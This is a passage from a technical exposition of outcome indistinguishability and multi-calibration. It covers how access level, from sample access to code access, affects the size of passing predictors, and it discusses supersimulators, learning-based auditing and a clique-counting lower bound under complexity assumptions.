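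These figures are upper bounds and can be far too high. Most of the 2^480,000 possible reports are gibberish, and many of the rest would lead to the same verdicts on nearly every file. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) uses a finer measure, metric entropy, to study how much data no-access OI needs. Metric entropy is roughly the logarithm of the number of members of a class needed to approximate all the others, so near-duplicates don't add to it.

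A developer can have enough data to pass 𝒜′ but too little computing time, because going through the tests one by one takes at least N steps per round. In the example with the leaked key, a 128-bit summary adds only about 35,000 files per round, which is plenty of data to identify the key. But a developer who doesn't have the key would need to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, and if the cryptography is sound, there is no much faster way. This gap between data and computing time seems to me the main reason not to read the proposition as an argument against inspecting models in advance.

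### Which kinds of oversight have this form

A written audit report has this form if the people who judge cases have only the report and the model's prediction. So does a list of topics on which the auditors distrust the model. A test using the list might return 1 when the case falls under a listed topic, the prediction is above 0.9 and the outcome is 0. Once the list is built into the test, it checks only predictions above 0.9 within one group, the cases on listed topics. Multi-calibration already covers this check if its collection of groups includes that one.

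A single risk score for the whole model is the weakest summary in the table. It is the same for every file, so it can't separate genuine files from simulated ones. Its only use is to select which of about a hundred tests to run.

The proposition doesn't cover oversight that reads the model's activations on the case at hand. An auditor can train a probe in advance and write all of its coefficients into the summary, but running the probe takes activations that don't exist until the case arrives, and a test that inspects the model only beforehand doesn't receive them. The proposition also doesn't cover a reviewer who reopens the model whenever a case looks odd, or who asks what it would have predicted if one fact about the patient were different.

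Giving the test the predictor's full code as the summary doesn't get around the limit either. The usual construction of a predictor that passes all sample-access tests of size s uses on the order of s/ε² gates, or 400s at ε = 0.05, ignoring constants. A test with s gates can't read most of that predictor's code, let alone run it.

### When the query depends on the case

The partner example in the previous section shows how much a test loses when its access ends before the file arrives. Every case in the second half shared its outcome with a partner in the first half, and a test could gain an advantage of 1/4 with one query about the partner.

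A lunchtime test can make that query only before the case is drawn, and the case determines which of 2⁵⁹ partners the test will need. If the test stores the outcomes of 10,000 partners, the chance that a second-half file belongs to one of them is about 2 in 10¹⁴. A cleverer summary wouldn't help much, because a test with any summary wired in is a sample-access test, and almost certainly no sample-access test with a billion gates has more than a tiny advantage here.

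The proof fails for tests that query the predictor after seeing the case, because replacing such a test would require hardwiring the answer to every query it might make for any case. Here those answers are the entire table of first-half outcomes, which no test of moderate size can hold. Dwork and colleagues conclude that the extra power of oracle access comes from choosing queries based on the sampled case.

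### Judging many files at once

The previous section showed that a board reading m files has advantage at most ε if no single-file test has advantage above ε/m. The argument relied on a test that places its one file among stored ones. This is a lunchtime test, because the stored files don't depend on the one that arrives later. At least one fixed choice of position and stored files does as well as the random average, so we can build that choice into the test, along with the predictions for those files.

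Together, the two results show that a sample-access guarantee at ε/m covers a board that studied the weights before the files were drawn and now reads m files with their predictions. The data requirement grows with the square of m. For a board with a 10,000-bit summary and a hundred files, limiting the advantage to 0.1 means keeping the advantage of any single-file test below 0.001, and the summary then adds about 6.9 billion files per round to the data requirement.

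Whether a board can gain that much from a stack depends on where the predictor's errors are. Suppose the predictor is exactly right for all but one in a thousand patients, and gives those patients no chance of survival when in fact they all survive. A single-file test that looks for these survivors has an advantage of 0.001. A board with a hundred files finds at least one such survivor with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, if the files are real, and never if they are simulated. Its advantage is therefore about 0.095, close to the limit of 0.1.

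Suppose instead that every patient has a 50.1% chance of survival and the predictor says 50%. The best single-file advantage is again 0.001. With a hundred files, a board's best test is to count survivors, which raises its advantage only to about 0.008. Small errors across all patients are much harder to detect from a hundred files than the same total error concentrated in a few patients.

Dwork and Tankala (2025) recall in *Supersimulators* that, for tests with unlimited computing power, if the best advantage with one sample is d, the best advantage with m samples is at most 1 − (1 − d)^m, which is at most m·d. The rare survivors reach the first bound exactly.

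To handle tests of limited size, Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan (2025), in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions Through Multicalibration*, replace each of the two distributions with a stand-in that small tests can't distinguish from the original. Limited tests on m samples from the originals then have about the same advantage as unlimited tests on m samples from the stand-ins. Dwork and Tankala show that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough to build the stand-ins. One direction of their result holds for tests of size s, while the other requires tests larger by a factor of about m/ε². They also prove a version without this gap, in which the size of the tests depends on the pair of distributions.

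*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), a follow-up by the same two authors, describes what a small circuit can learn from a set of labelled cases. An unknown rule gives each case a definite yes or no, and a circuit of size s must decide from m labelled cases, drawn uniformly, whether the rule has some property. If the circuit can do this reliably, the property depends approximately on the rule's average outcomes in a fixed set of groups, and a circuit of size 2^O(m)·s can sort cases into those groups. With only a handful of cases, such a board is therefore in effect checking group averages, as multi-accuracy does, although the bound on the number of groups grows doubly exponentially with m.

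## Building a predictor that passes, and what each level costs

The data estimates in the previous section assumed that someone builds the predictor in rounds. Dwork and colleagues use this procedure at all four levels of access. It ends after a limited number of rounds whatever Nature is like, but the size of the resulting predictor depends heavily on how much access the tests have. If no test may have an advantage above 0.1, the bound on the predictor's size under sample access is about a hundred times the number of gates in a single test. If each test may make ten queries, the bound rises to nearly 10⁴³ times that number.

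### One correction at a time

The procedure, Algorithm 1 in their paper, goes as follows:

1. Start with the predictor p that gives every case a probability of 1/2.
2. Search the class 𝒜 for a test A whose advantage against the current p is above ε. If there is none, stop and return p.
3. Otherwise, let Δ be the advantage with its sign, Pr[A(i, o*; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p) = 1]. Change every prediction p(i) to p(i) + (Δ/2)·(A(i, 1; p) − A(i, 0; p)), replace anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1, and go back to step 2.

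As before, the difference A(i, 1; p) − A(i, 0; p) is 1 where only a "yes" makes the test return 1, −1 where only a "no" does, and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the test returns 1 more often on genuine files than on simulated ones, so Δ is positive. The algorithm then raises the prediction wherever the difference is 1 and lowers it wherever the difference is −1. If the test still returns the same value for each file and outcome after the update, both changes make it return 1 more often on simulated files, which narrows the gap.

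We can try this on the earlier example with four equally likely cases, starting from the predictions in that table instead of from 1/2. Let ε be 0.1, and let the class contain only the test that returns 1 when the prediction is at least 0.7 and the outcome is 1. Its advantage was 0.2, and Δ is −0.2 because the test returns 1 only on simulated files. The update lowers b's prediction by 0.1, to 0.7. That still meets the threshold, so a second update follows:

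| | Prediction for b | Δ | Average squared distance from p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.445 |
| After one update | 0.7 | −0.175 | 0.408 |
| After two updates | 0.6125 | 0 | 0.379 |

Now no prediction reaches 0.7, so the test always returns 0 and the algorithm stops. The predictor still has a and b the wrong way round, because no test in this class can detect that any more. If the algorithm had started from 1/2, it would have stopped immediately, with an average squared distance of only 0.25.

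### Why it stops

Let D be the average squared distance between the predictor and Nature, E[(p*(i) − p(i))²]. Nobody can compute D without knowing p*, but the proof only needs to know how much D falls. Write δ(i) for the difference A(i, 1; p) − A(i, 0; p). An update moves each prediction by Δ·δ(i)/2, and multiplying out the squares gives

D before − D after = Δ · E[(p* − p) · δ] − (Δ²/4) · E[δ²]

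The signed version of the earlier advantage formula gives E[(p* − p)·δ] = Δ. Since δ² is at most 1, D falls by at least Δ² − Δ²/4 = 3Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4. Clipping the predictions to [0, 1] cannot increase D, because p* lies in that range.

The constant prediction 1/2 is never more than 1/2 away from p*, so D starts at 1/4 or less. It can't fall below 0. The number of updates is therefore at most

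(1/4) / (3ε²/4) = 1/(3ε²)

The limit is 33 for ε = 0.1 and 133 for ε = 0.05. If a developer starts from an existing model, D may be up to 1, so the limit is four times as high.

D can still be far from 0 when the algorithm stops. In the hidden-halves example, the constant prediction 1/2 passes every efficient test, so the algorithm makes no updates and D stays at 1/4.

A developer can't observe D directly, but can check whether a correction reduced it by comparing the average squared error on fresh files before and after. That error, measured against real outcomes, equals D plus a term that depends only on Nature, so every update lowers both D and the error by the same amount.

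The factor 1/2 in step 3 is cautious. Moving by the full Δ would lower D by at least Δ² and bring the limit at ε = 0.1 down to 25 updates. But Δ is estimated from a finite number of files. With the half step, an update lowers D as long as the estimate has the right sign and is less than four times the true value, whereas the proof for the full step only covers estimates less than twice the true value.

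### Tests that look at a predictor still under construction

The procedure looks circular at the upper levels. The finished predictor has to pass tests that query it or read its code, but the algorithm needs the outputs of those tests to build the predictor.

Dwork and colleagues resolve this by running each round's tests on the current predictor. If no test has an advantage above ε, the procedure stops and returns that predictor, which is the same one the tests inspected. If some test does, its outputs define an ordinary function δ of the case, and the update proceeds as before.

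The tests' outputs may change in the next round because they are applied to a different predictor. A test that had no advantage in round 3 may have a large one in round 4. The limit of 33 updates still holds, because it doesn't depend on which tests caused them. The proof would work even if the class of tests changed completely from one round to the next.

### The prediction on the file

The number of updates is the same at every level, so the differences in circuit size come from how much each update adds.

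At the sample-access level, each update runs the failing test twice, once with the outcome set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and then needs a multiplication, an addition and a cut-off at 0 and 1. Rounding the predictions to a precision of about ε keeps the circuit for this arithmetic small but increases the number of updates by a constant factor. If the tests have s gates and the arithmetic takes no more than s, each update adds at most 3s gates. The circuit already computes the current prediction for the case, which the test needs as input, so a wire can carry it to both runs.

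Ignoring the loss from rounding, 33 updates add up to 99s gates. In general the predictor needs O(s/ε²) gates, meaning at most some constant times s/ε². This bound doesn't depend on p*, so some predictor of this size passes even if nature is a gigantic table of coin tosses.

With no-access tests, the circuit is the same size but faster. These tests don't take the prediction as input, so the circuit can run the tests from all rounds in parallel and then combine their outputs. A sample-access test from round 20 can't run until the prediction from round 19 has been computed.

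### Queries about other cases

The circuit for p computes the prediction only for the case it is given, so a test that queries another case can't reuse that output. Each such query needs a full copy of the current predictor, run on different inputs, because the finished predictor can't contain query gates that refer back to itself.

Let s_t be the predictor's size after t updates, and suppose each test has s gates and makes up to q queries. The next version contains two runs of the test with q copies of the predictor in each, one further copy for the existing prediction, and the arithmetic:

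s_{t+1} ≤ 2(s + q·s_t) + s_t + s = 3s + (2q + 1)·s_t

So each update adds 3s gates and multiplies what was already there by 2q + 1. The constant 1/2 takes practically no gates, and after T updates the size is at most

3s · ((2q + 1)^T − 1) / (2q)

With ten queries per test, the multiplier is 21, and 33 updates give about 6 × 10⁴² times s. Dwork and colleagues state the general bound as s·q^{O(1/ε²)}, when q is at least the number of bits in a case. The next section discusses whether a different construction could avoid such growth.

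We could still keep the predictor short by writing it as a program in which each version calls the previous one as a subroutine. The program would take longer to run, though, because each call would trigger up to 2q + 1 further calls.

These are upper bounds, and the example with partners shows how loose they can be. The test that looks up the partner's outcome with a single query has an advantage of 1/4, so the first update moves every second-half prediction from 1/2 by 1/8 toward the true outcome. Each update removes a quarter of the remaining error, which falls from 0.5 to 0.375, 0.281, 0.211 and then 0.158. After four updates the advantage is 0.079, so the predictor passes this test at ε = 0.1.

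Each of the four updates triples the circuit, so the construction ends up with 81 copies of the lookup table. A programmer who understood the failed test would use one copy, setting the first bit to 0 and looking up the answer.

### Tests that read the code

At the top level, the size of a test may depend on n, the length of the predictor's description, which is about s_t·log s_t bits. Each update again adds two runs of the failing test, now with the current predictor's description as a fixed input. How fast the predictor grows therefore depends on how fast test size may grow with n, and Dwork and colleagues work out three cases.

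Suppose the tests stay much smaller than the predictor. In addition to a fixed number s of gates, they may use (n/log n)^δ more, for some δ below 1. With δ = 1/2, that is roughly the square root of the predictor's size, or 10,000 extra gates against a predictor with a hundred million. A quantity that grows by its own square root in each round grows about as fast as the square numbers, since going from t² to (t + 1)² adds 2t + 1. The number of rounds is at most about 1/ε², so the size comes to about s/ε⁴. For general δ the bound is

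O(s · ε^(−2/(1−δ)))

At ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this is 10⁴·s for δ = 1/2 and 10²⁰·s for δ = 0.9.

Such tests can read selected parts of the code, but they can't run a large predictor, so they can't work out its prediction for the case on the file. We could also print that prediction on the file, and the same recurrence would hold because the circuit has already computed the number. This small extension isn't in the paper, but it makes the result more useful by giving a modest bound for tests that combine sample access with a limited look at the code.

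Now let the tests be large enough to run the predictor q times from its description. This brings back the growth caused by queries and makes it somewhat worse. A directly wired copy takes s_t gates, but decoding the description and running it takes s_t·(log s_t)^c. If decoding makes each run thirty times as expensive, every round multiplies the size by roughly another 30. The full bound is

s · q^{O(1/ε²)} · (1/ε)^{O(1/ε²)} · (log(s·q))^{O(1/ε²)}

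Finally, the tests may grow as a fixed power of the description's length, with up to (s + n)^k gates. This is enough to analyze the code in ways that go far beyond running it. Each update now raises the size to a power instead of multiplying it. If k is 2, the size goes from s to roughly s², then s⁴, then s⁸. The general bound is s^(2^{O(1/ε²)}), which is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

The table below compares the bounds, leaving out the loss from rounding. The last column is for tests with s + n² gates and also leaves out constants and logarithms.

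| ε | Updates | Prediction on the file | One query | Ten queries | Code, s + n² gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 9s | 39s | 1,389s | s⁴ |
| 0.2 | 8 | 24s | 9,840s | 6 × 10⁹ s | s¹²⁸ |
| 0.1 | 33 | 99s | 8 × 10¹⁵ s | 6 × 10⁴² s | s to the power 4 × 10⁹ |
| 0.05 | 133 | 399s | 4 × 10⁶³ s | 10¹⁷⁵ s | s to the power 5 × 10³⁹ |

For tests that start from a thousand gates, the last entry in the ε = 0.1 row is a number with about 13 billion digits.

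With the first row's ε of 0.3, a predictor could be completely wrong about a fifth of all patients, right about the rest, and still pass. The bounds in that row look manageable, but guarantees about smaller groups need a smaller ε, which makes the bounds for queries and code enormous.

### What the code adds if a test can have it built in

Code access makes a predictor harder to build, which may seem odd because a finished predictor's code is a fixed string. Any code-access test A(i, o, ⟨p̃⟩) of that predictor behaves exactly like a no-access test with the string built in, just as a lunchtime test behaved like a sample-access test with its summary built in. If the predictor passes all no-access tests of that size, including the built-in string, it also passes A.

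But a lunchtime summary had only t bits, so a developer could cover every possible summary in advance. The length of the predictor's code isn't fixed, because it depends on which tests the predictor has to pass.

Suppose we want to pass every code-access test that is somewhat larger than the predictor's description. We choose a size S and build a predictor that passes all no-access tests with up to S gates. At ε = 0.1, the construction produces a predictor with about 100S gates, and its description is longer still. The code-access tests therefore have more than 100S gates, but the guarantee covers only tests with up to S gates. If we raise S to cover them, both the predictor and the tests grow.

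The difficulty is that we must fix the tests before the predictor exists. Hu and Vadhan require the same order in their results. For every polynomial limit on the size of the tests, there is a predictor of larger polynomial size that passes every test within that limit.

The predictor can fail only a limited number of tests, because the revision after each failure brings it closer to p* by at least 3ε²/4. At ε = 0.1, it can fail at most 33 times.

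### Supersimulators

Dwork and Tankala noticed that this stopping argument applies to circuits in general, even when no test reads the predictor's code. It proves the surprising result that a predictor can pass all tests up to a size much larger than its own. They call such a predictor a *supersimulator*.

In the usual result, by contrast, the predictor is larger than the tests it passes. In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved the *complexity-theoretic regularity lemma*, which amounts to the no-access level of outcome indistinguishability. For any Nature and any size s, some predictor with O(s/ε²) gates passes all tests with up to s gates.

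The supersimulator result applies when Nature is any rule g that assigns a yes or no to every n-bit case, with all cases equally likely. For any power k and any ε, there is a size s and a predictor with at most s gates such that no test with up to s^k gates has an advantage above ε. The size s depends on g, but it lies between the same two limits for every g, n and n^(k^{O(1/ε²)}). For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, Dwork and Tankala give n^(10³⁰⁰) as a safe upper limit. This is polynomial in n, but no computer could hold a circuit that large.

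The proof uses Algorithm 1 with a class of tests that grows in every round. If the current predictor has s gates, the algorithm searches all tests with up to s^k gates. If one of them has an advantage above ε, the algorithm uses it to update the predictor. The new predictor has somewhat more than s^k gates, and the next search covers tests up to the kth power of that new size. After at most 1/(3ε²) updates, some predictor has to pass.

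An argument in the 2009 paper seemed to rule this out. For a given predictor size s′, it uses a rule g drawn at random from a family of functions computable with only slightly more than n·s′ gates. Almost certainly, every circuit with s′ gates has a correlation of at most 1/10 with g. Every predictor of size s′ then fails a test that computes g and compares it with the outcome, even though the test is only about n times larger than the predictor.

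The argument works only if we fix the size s′ before choosing the rule g. With supersimulators, g comes first, and the proof then finds a size that suits it. For the g in this example, slightly more than n·s′ gates are enough, because a predictor of that size can compute g outright and so passes every test of any size.

A later lower bound, from 2018, shows that predictors that use the tests as black boxes must call them on the order of 1/ε² times. Although this suggests that the predictors must be larger than the tests by about the same factor, it doesn't force a supersimulator to be larger than the tests it finally passes, because a supersimulator calls the small tests from earlier rounds.

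Supersimulators give code-access outcome indistinguishability for constant ε. If the size of code-access tests is limited to a fixed power of the description's length, we can choose k large enough for all of them to have fewer than s^k gates. Building the predictor's code into each test turns it into a no-access test small enough for the supersimulator to pass. Conversely, a predictor that passes code-access tests of polynomial size also passes all tests of that size that ignore the code. Dwork and Tankala therefore present their lemma as a rephrasing of the last of the three code-access theorems. The lemma has the same doubly exponential dependence on 1/ε² as that theorem.

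The lower levels then require no extra work, because a test large enough to run the predictor can compute its prediction for the case at hand or any other, and use it to check calibration within groups.

A second construction in the same paper lets ε shrink as the predictor grows. It produces two predictors that are close in average squared distance. The larger one passes tests far bigger than the smaller one, with ε as small as we like, but it isn't shown to pass tests larger than itself at such a small ε. The smaller one does pass tests far bigger than itself, but only with an ε that doesn't shrink in this way.

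### Models that are already the best of their size

The stopping argument also applies to predictors not built with Algorithm 1. If the best predictor with s gates (the one with the lowest average squared error) fails some test with s′ gates, an update produces a predictor with at most about s + 3s′ gates whose average squared error is at least 3ε²/4 lower. So if no predictor of that larger size improves on the best s-gate predictor by this much, the best s-gate predictor already passes every test with s′ gates.

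Always predicting 1/2 gives an average squared error of exactly 1/4, whatever the outcomes are. So as we move up a series of sizes, the lowest possible error can fall by 3ε²/4 or more at most 33 times when ε is 0.1. At all the remaining steps, the best predictor passes.

In their first paper on the subject, Dwork and Tankala cite a 2024 result that minimizing squared error over all neural networks of a given size produces a multi-calibrated predictor, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. This may help explain why ordinary training can give good calibration within groups that nobody specified during training. But the result applies to the network with the lowest error over the whole population, which training on a finite sample may not find. If a developer trains a larger network and sees no improvement, that is some evidence that the original size is not unlucky, though the larger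 network may just have trained badly.

### Finding a test that fails

These theorems show that predictors of a certain size exist. Building one requires step 2, the search for a test with an advantage above ε, which can be much harder than any other step in the algorithm.

There are fewer than e^17,000 sample-access tests that have up to 1,000 gates and read a 60-bit case, an outcome and a 10-bit prediction. At ε = 0.1, about 1.7 million files per round are therefore enough, up to a constant factor. But trying the tests one by one would take up to e^17,000 steps.

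In the first round, when every prediction is 1/2, the search for a failing test amounts to the familiar machine learning problem of finding a rule that predicts outcomes noticeably better than chance. Suppose a test uses a rule to guess yes or no for each case, and returns 1 if the guess matches the outcome. On simulated files, the test returns 1 half the time. If the rule is right about a fraction 1/2 + x of real cases, the test's advantage is x.

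Computer scientists call this *weak agnostic learning*. The learner receives labelled cases and a class of rules, and assumes nothing about where the labels come from. If some rule in the class correlates with the labels above a set threshold, the learner must return a rule with some smaller but still noticeable correlation. For many classes, nobody knows a fast way to do this. For the cryptographic version of the hidden halves, a fast method would break the cryptography.

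*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced multi-calibration, proves that multi-calibration and weak agnostic learning can each be reduced to the other. A weak agnostic learner that runs in time T for a collection of groups yields an algorithm for multi-calibration on those groups that runs in T times a polynomial in 1/α and 1/γ, where α is the permitted error and γ is the minimum group size. Conversely, any algorithm that achieves multi-calibration for every possible Nature yields a weak agnostic learner that is slower by only a polynomial factor. So no construction can avoid the learning problem in the worst case, though a particular Nature may be much easier.

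*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) treats the search for a calibration violation as a separate task, "auditing with a witness", and proves that it is equivalent to agnostic learning. If a violation larger than α exists, the auditor must return a specific violation of size at least β. The task gets easier as β decreases and harder as α decreases.

In Algorithm 1, the predictor also gets larger if the auditor returns weaker tests. Suppose the auditor detects every failure above 0.1 but may return a test with an advantage of only 0.05. Each update may then lower D by as little as 3 × 0.05²/4, and the limit on updates rises from 33 to 133. At the sample-access level, this makes the predictor four times as large. With ten queries per test, the bound on its size rises from nearly 10⁴³·s to 10¹⁷⁵·s.

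The search is much easier if the class has a structure that learning algorithms can exploit. Finding a test with a large advantage means finding a function δ that correlates with the predictor's errors, o* − p. If the class consists of small decision trees, for example, a developer can fit a tree to those errors, add a fraction of its output to the predictions, and then fit another tree to the errors that remain. This standard technique is called *boosting*, and Dwork and colleagues describe their algorithm as a variant of it.

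It is easier still if the tests form a short list. An auditor with a thousand finished programs can run all of them in every round. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so at ε = 0.1 some 700 files per round are enough, up to a constant factor, even if the programs read the predictor's code. The remaining difficulty is that the predictor grows, because it has to include a copy of every program it failed, along with everything that program looked up.

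## Why queries to the predictor can make the guarantee expensive

The construction in the previous section adds another copy of the predictor for every query, so the predictor's size can multiply in each round. Dwork and colleagues prove that for some Natures, no construction can avoid this growth, provided that a well-studied counting problem is as hard as it appears to be. They design a Nature in which tests that use little computation can check outcomes that take a great deal of computation to determine, because the tests can get most of the computation done by querying the predictor.

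### A ladder of functions

The cases fall into m equally likely groups, called rungs. A case on rung j contains an input x, and its outcome is f_j(x), where f₁, f₂, …, f_m are yes-or-no functions, each harder to compute than the one before. This Nature is deterministic, so p* is always 0 or 1.

There is one test for each rung. Test A₁ returns 0 unless the file comes from the first rung. If it does, the test computes f₁(x) and returns 1 if the result matches the outcome on the file. To pass A₁, a predictor has to do about as much computation as the test does.

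Test A₂ checks files from the second rung, where f₂ is too hard for it to compute alone. But suppose there is a *downward self-reduction*, a quick way to work out f₂(x) from the values of f₁ on other inputs. A predictor that has passed A₁ must be nearly right on the first rung, so A₂ can query it there instead of computing f₁, and each query counts as a single gate. A₃ then queries the predictor about the second rung, and so on up the ladder. Every test still needs few gates while the functions get harder, and a predictor that passes all m tests has to compute f_m for most inputs, however long that takes.

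### Counting cliques

Dwork and colleagues use cliques to build such a ladder. A *clique* is a set of members of a network who are all linked to one another. On rung j, the input is a network with d members, and the function depends on how many cliques of size j the network contains.

To count the cliques of size 10 among 1,000 people, we take each person in turn, keep only the people they know, and count the cliques of size 9 in that smaller network. This counts every clique of size 10 ten times, once for each member, so we add up the 1,000 answers and divide by ten.

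A test can do this with 1,000 queries about cliques of size 9. A program without the predictor would have to answer each of those queries in the same way, so it would face a million questions about cliques of size 8 and a billion about size 7. The predictors in the previous section grew through the same kind of multiplication.

The outcome has to be yes or no, but a count is a number. A technique that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 turns the count into a single bit. Each case also contains a random string of bits r, the same length as the count in binary. The outcome is 1 if the number of positions where r and the count both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. If the count is 6 (110 in binary) and r is 011, both have a 1 only in the middle position, so the outcome is 1. To recover a digit of the count, a test queries the predictor with a random r, then again with the bit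 of r in that digit's position flipped. The correct answers differ exactly when the digit is 1.

### Correcting the predictor's mistakes

So far we have assumed that the predictor's answers are right, but passing a test only means that they are right for most cases on that rung. This isn't enough for a test that needs 1,000 correct answers. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, all 1,000 would be right about once in 600 million attempts. The queries also all concern the acquaintances of a single person, so they aren't a random sample, and the predictor could be wrong about every network of that kind if such networks are rare overall.

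The functions therefore also need a *random self-reduction*, a procedure that turns a question about one particular network into several questions about random networks and finds the right answer even if some of the replies are wrong. Goldreich and Guy Rothblum found one for clique counting in 2018. It takes about d² steps, and its number of queries grows only as a power of log d. For any network, it returns the right count with probability at least 2/3, as long as the replies are wrong for less than about a quarter of random networks. Repeating it and taking a majority vote makes errors as rare as a test needs.

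Reductions of this kind usually rely on polynomials. Two points determine a straight line, so if we read off five points and one is wrong, the other four still determine the line. The number of cliques in a network is a polynomial in the entries of the table that records who knows whom. We can evaluate this polynomial at points that each look random but lie on one curve through the network we care about, correct the wrong values, and recover the number of cliques in that network.

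Turning counts into yes-or-no outcomes reduces this tolerance. Recovering a digit takes two answers, so it works reliably only if fewer than a quarter of the answers about that network are wrong. Multiplying this quarter by the quarter that the random self-reduction tolerates gives 1/16, so the ladder can tolerate just under 6.25% wrong answers.

### Climbing the ladder

Dwork and colleagues set ε to 1/(100m), which is one hundredth of a rung's share of the cases. Test A₁ returns 1 on every genuine first-rung file, so if the predictor passes, A₁ must return 1 on at least 99% of the simulated ones. This means at most 1% of the simulated first-rung outcomes are wrong. A prediction on the wrong side of 1/2 produces a wrong simulated outcome at least half the time, so at most 2% of the predictions can be on the wrong side. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 therefore gives the right outcome for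 at least 98% of the first rung.

Suppose the rounded predictions are right for at least 94% of rung j − 1. With the corrections above, test A_j computes f_j(x) correctly with probability at least 99%, for every x. It therefore returns 1 on at least 99% of the genuine files from rung j. If the predictor passes, the test also returns 1 on at least 98% of the simulated files. The test nearly always returns 0 when the outcome is wrong, so fewer than 3% of the simulated outcomes are wrong, and fewer than 6% of the predictions are on the wrong side of 1/2.

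The predictor is then right for at least 94% of rung j as well, and the same argument applies to the next rung. Errors don't build up, because each test corrects the predictor's mistakes on one rung before using those answers to check the next. The error rate on each rung is at most 6%, just below the ladder's tolerance of 6.25%.

At the top level, we can answer the random self-reduction's queries with the predictor, which gives an algorithm that computes f_m correctly on every input. The predictor must therefore be nearly as slow as the fastest algorithm for f_m.

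Theorem 6.4 in their paper states this for any ladder of yes-or-no functions with these properties. Let ℓ be the time that any randomized algorithm needs to compute the functions. Suppose that the downward self-reduction takes time t_Q and makes q_Q queries, and the random self-reduction takes time t_R and makes q_R queries. The m tests then run in time

O(t_Q + t_R · q_Q · log q_Q)

and every predictor that runs in time o(ℓ/q_R − t_R) fails at least one of them at ε = 1/(100m), for infinitely many input lengths. (The o means that the predictor's time grows more slowly than the expression in brackets.)

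### Two versions of the result

The result for cliques assumes that, for some α > 0, no randomized algorithm counts cliques of size k in time o(d^(αk)). Under this assumption, Theorem 5 gives a Nature and a set of tests that each run in about d³ steps and make about d queries. Any predictor that passes all of them at ε = 1/(100k) must take at least d^(αk) time, up to logarithmic factors.

For networks of 1,000 members and cliques of up to size 30, if α is 1/2, each test takes 10⁹ steps and a predictor that passes needs 10⁴⁵ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the tests received only the prediction on the file, the previous section's construction would need about 10¹⁶ gates to pass every test of 10⁹ gates.

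Theorem 6 needs a weaker assumption, BPP ≠ PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it takes. BPP contains those a randomized algorithm can solve in a reasonable amount of time. Almost all complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. The ladder comes from a problem that Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan constructed in 2007, which is as hard as anything in PSPACE and has both kinds of self-reduction.

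| | Clique counting | BPP ≠ PSPACE |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of d | members of the network | bits in a case |
| Number of rungs | k, fixed | grows as a power of d |
| ε | 1/(100k) | shrinks as a power of 1/d |
| Time for each test | about d³ | a power of d |
| Time for a passing predictor | about d^(αk) | more than any power of d |
| Time to compute Nature's outcomes | a power of d for fixed k | up to exponential in a power of d |

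The PSPACE version is weaker because it rules out only predictors that pass at an ε that shrinks as the cases get longer, and because it needs a Nature whose outcomes may take exponential time to compute. In the clique version, both ε and the exponent of the time needed to compute the outcomes stay fixed as d grows.

Neither version covers ε = 0.1. The smallest clique size worth counting is 3, for which the theorem requires an ε of 1/300. Better constants would help only a little. Each test applies to one rung, so its advantage against a predictor that always returns 1/2 is at most 1/(2m), and at ε = 0.1 that predictor passes any ladder with five or more equal rungs. The previous section's bound of nearly 10⁴³ times the size of a test, for ten queries at ε = 0.1, therefore has no matching lower bound. Even for very small ε, the bounds differ: the exponent of d is at least of order 1/ε in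 the lower bound and at most of order 1/ε² in the construction.

### Tests that read the code

The lower bound also holds for tests that receive the predictor's code, if they are large enough to run it about d times, which is how often the ladder's tests query the predictor. They can then run the code instead of making queries. Each of these tests is larger than the predictor it examines, but any predictor much faster than d^(αk) still fails one of them.

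If the tests are too small to run the predictor, no such bound can hold, because the previous section's construction passes them with a modest number of gates. The same is true if the tests can run the predictor only a fixed number of times. For fixed ε, the construction then needs only s times a power of log s gates, where s is the size of the tests apart from the part that runs the predictor. So the need for many more gates comes from letting the number of queries grow with the size of the cases.

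### The assumption after October 2026

When the paper came out, much of the evidence for the clique assumption came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, N. 3SAT is the problem of setting N yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables.

The link to cliques comes from problems such as fitting N exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once, where any two exams may share a student. If the exams are split into k equal blocks, each block has at most 3^(N/k) timetables. Each valid block timetable becomes a member of a network, and two members are linked if they come from different blocks and don't clash. A clique of size k is then a valid timetable for all the exams. An algorithm that finds such cliques in time d^(αk) would find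 a timetable in about 3^(αN) steps, and ETH implies that α can't be arbitrarily small.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^O(N · log log N / √(log N))

The improvement over exponential time is slight. With a million variables, the factor log log N / √(log N) is still about 0.97, ignoring the hidden constant. But the factor tends to 0, which is enough to refute ETH. The algorithms also count solutions, so the corresponding hypothesis about counting is false too.

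This removes an argument for the clique assumption but doesn't show that the assumption is false. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that the reductions go only one way, and that nobody knows how to turn the new algorithms into one that finds cliques of size k in time f(k)·d^(o(k)). The obvious approach is to write the clique problem as a list of conditions, using log₂ d variables to name each of the k members. Each missing link then needs a condition on 2·log₂ d variables, but the new algorithms only handle conditions of a fixed length. Breaking the long conditions into short ones adds far too many variables.

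Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out algorithms that run in time 2^(L^(1−δ)) for every δ above 0, where L is the length of the list of conditions, and many results that used to depend on ETH still follow from it. The hypothesis doesn't help here, because a clique algorithm that takes time d^(αk) yields only a 2^O(αN) algorithm for the exam timetable, which the hypothesis allows for every fixed α.

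#### Faster clique algorithms

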